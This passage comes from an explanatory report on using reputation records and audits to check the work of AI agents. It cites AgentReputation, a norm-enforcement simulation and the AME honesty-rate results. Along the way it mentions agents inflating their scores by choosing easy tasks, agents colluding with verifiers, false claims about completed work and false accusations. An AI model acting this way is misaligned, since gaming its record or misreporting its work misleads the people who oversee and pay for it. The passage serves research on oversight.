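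That is a sensible choice between the two agents. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents could inflate their scores by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks, and separate cards also make this harder. But the second agent still failed 15% of its audits, and with only 30 audits, its true failure rate could easily be above 25%. Its record justifies hiring it but not skipping the expert review, which the client in the example requires anyway.

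AgentReputation would also need actual detection rates to set an audit rate. A ranking shows that expert review is stronger than a test suite, but the cost and the deterrence formula both depend on whether a check catches 50% or 90% of false claims. Chishti and colleagues list measuring the strength of checks as an open problem.

Another difficulty is that trusted agents given more access to data and tools can do more damage. If access to the live database raises the harm from a false claim from $200 to $5,000, the break-even rate for a $5 check falls from about 3.1% to about 0.13%. An agent's record may therefore be good enough to earn the access but not to justify less checking afterwards.

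Chishti and colleagues describe a concept that they haven't built or tested. They also leave open how newcomers should start, how to check work on private data, and how to stop agents and verifiers from colluding, though they suggest assigning verifiers at random to address collusion.

### What researchers have tested

Simulations provide some evidence that reputation and audits work better together. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), agents report one another's misconduct, and each report adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the accused. A resource-intensive check runs only when the score reaches a threshold. A reporter that makes false accusations loses reputation until its reports barely count. This method was more accurate and used fewer resources than the simpler methods in the same study, but a reporter that mixes true and false accusations can keep some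 influence indefinitely. With one setting, the reputation of a reporter that was right half the time settled at 0.25.

*AME* (2026), a proposal for crediting contributors in markets for generative AI, comes closer to measuring how many audits a reputation can replace. It simulated 100 agents that learned from rewards and penalties over 500 rounds.

| Arrangement | Final honesty rate |
|---|---|
| Audit everything, with stakes | 98.8% |
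| Audit 10%, with stakes | 89.1% |
| Audit 10%, with stakes and reputation | 95.7% |

Adding reputation had about the same effect as raising the audit rate from 10% to 14%. It cut the number of audits needed for the same level of honesty by nearly a third, which is useful but far from a replacement for auditing.

Whether auditing less is worthwhile depends on how much harm each uncaught false claim does. Suppose those honesty rates applied to 1,000 repairs, with $5 checks that catch 80% of false claims. If each uncaught claim costs $200, auditing everything costs about $5,500 in checks and losses, while auditing 10% with reputation costs about $8,400. If each uncaught claim costs $50, full auditing costs about $5,100 and auditing 10% with reputation costs about $2,500. However, the simulated agents could all learn to avoid penalties, so the results don't show how reputation would affect false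 claims that come from honest mistakes.
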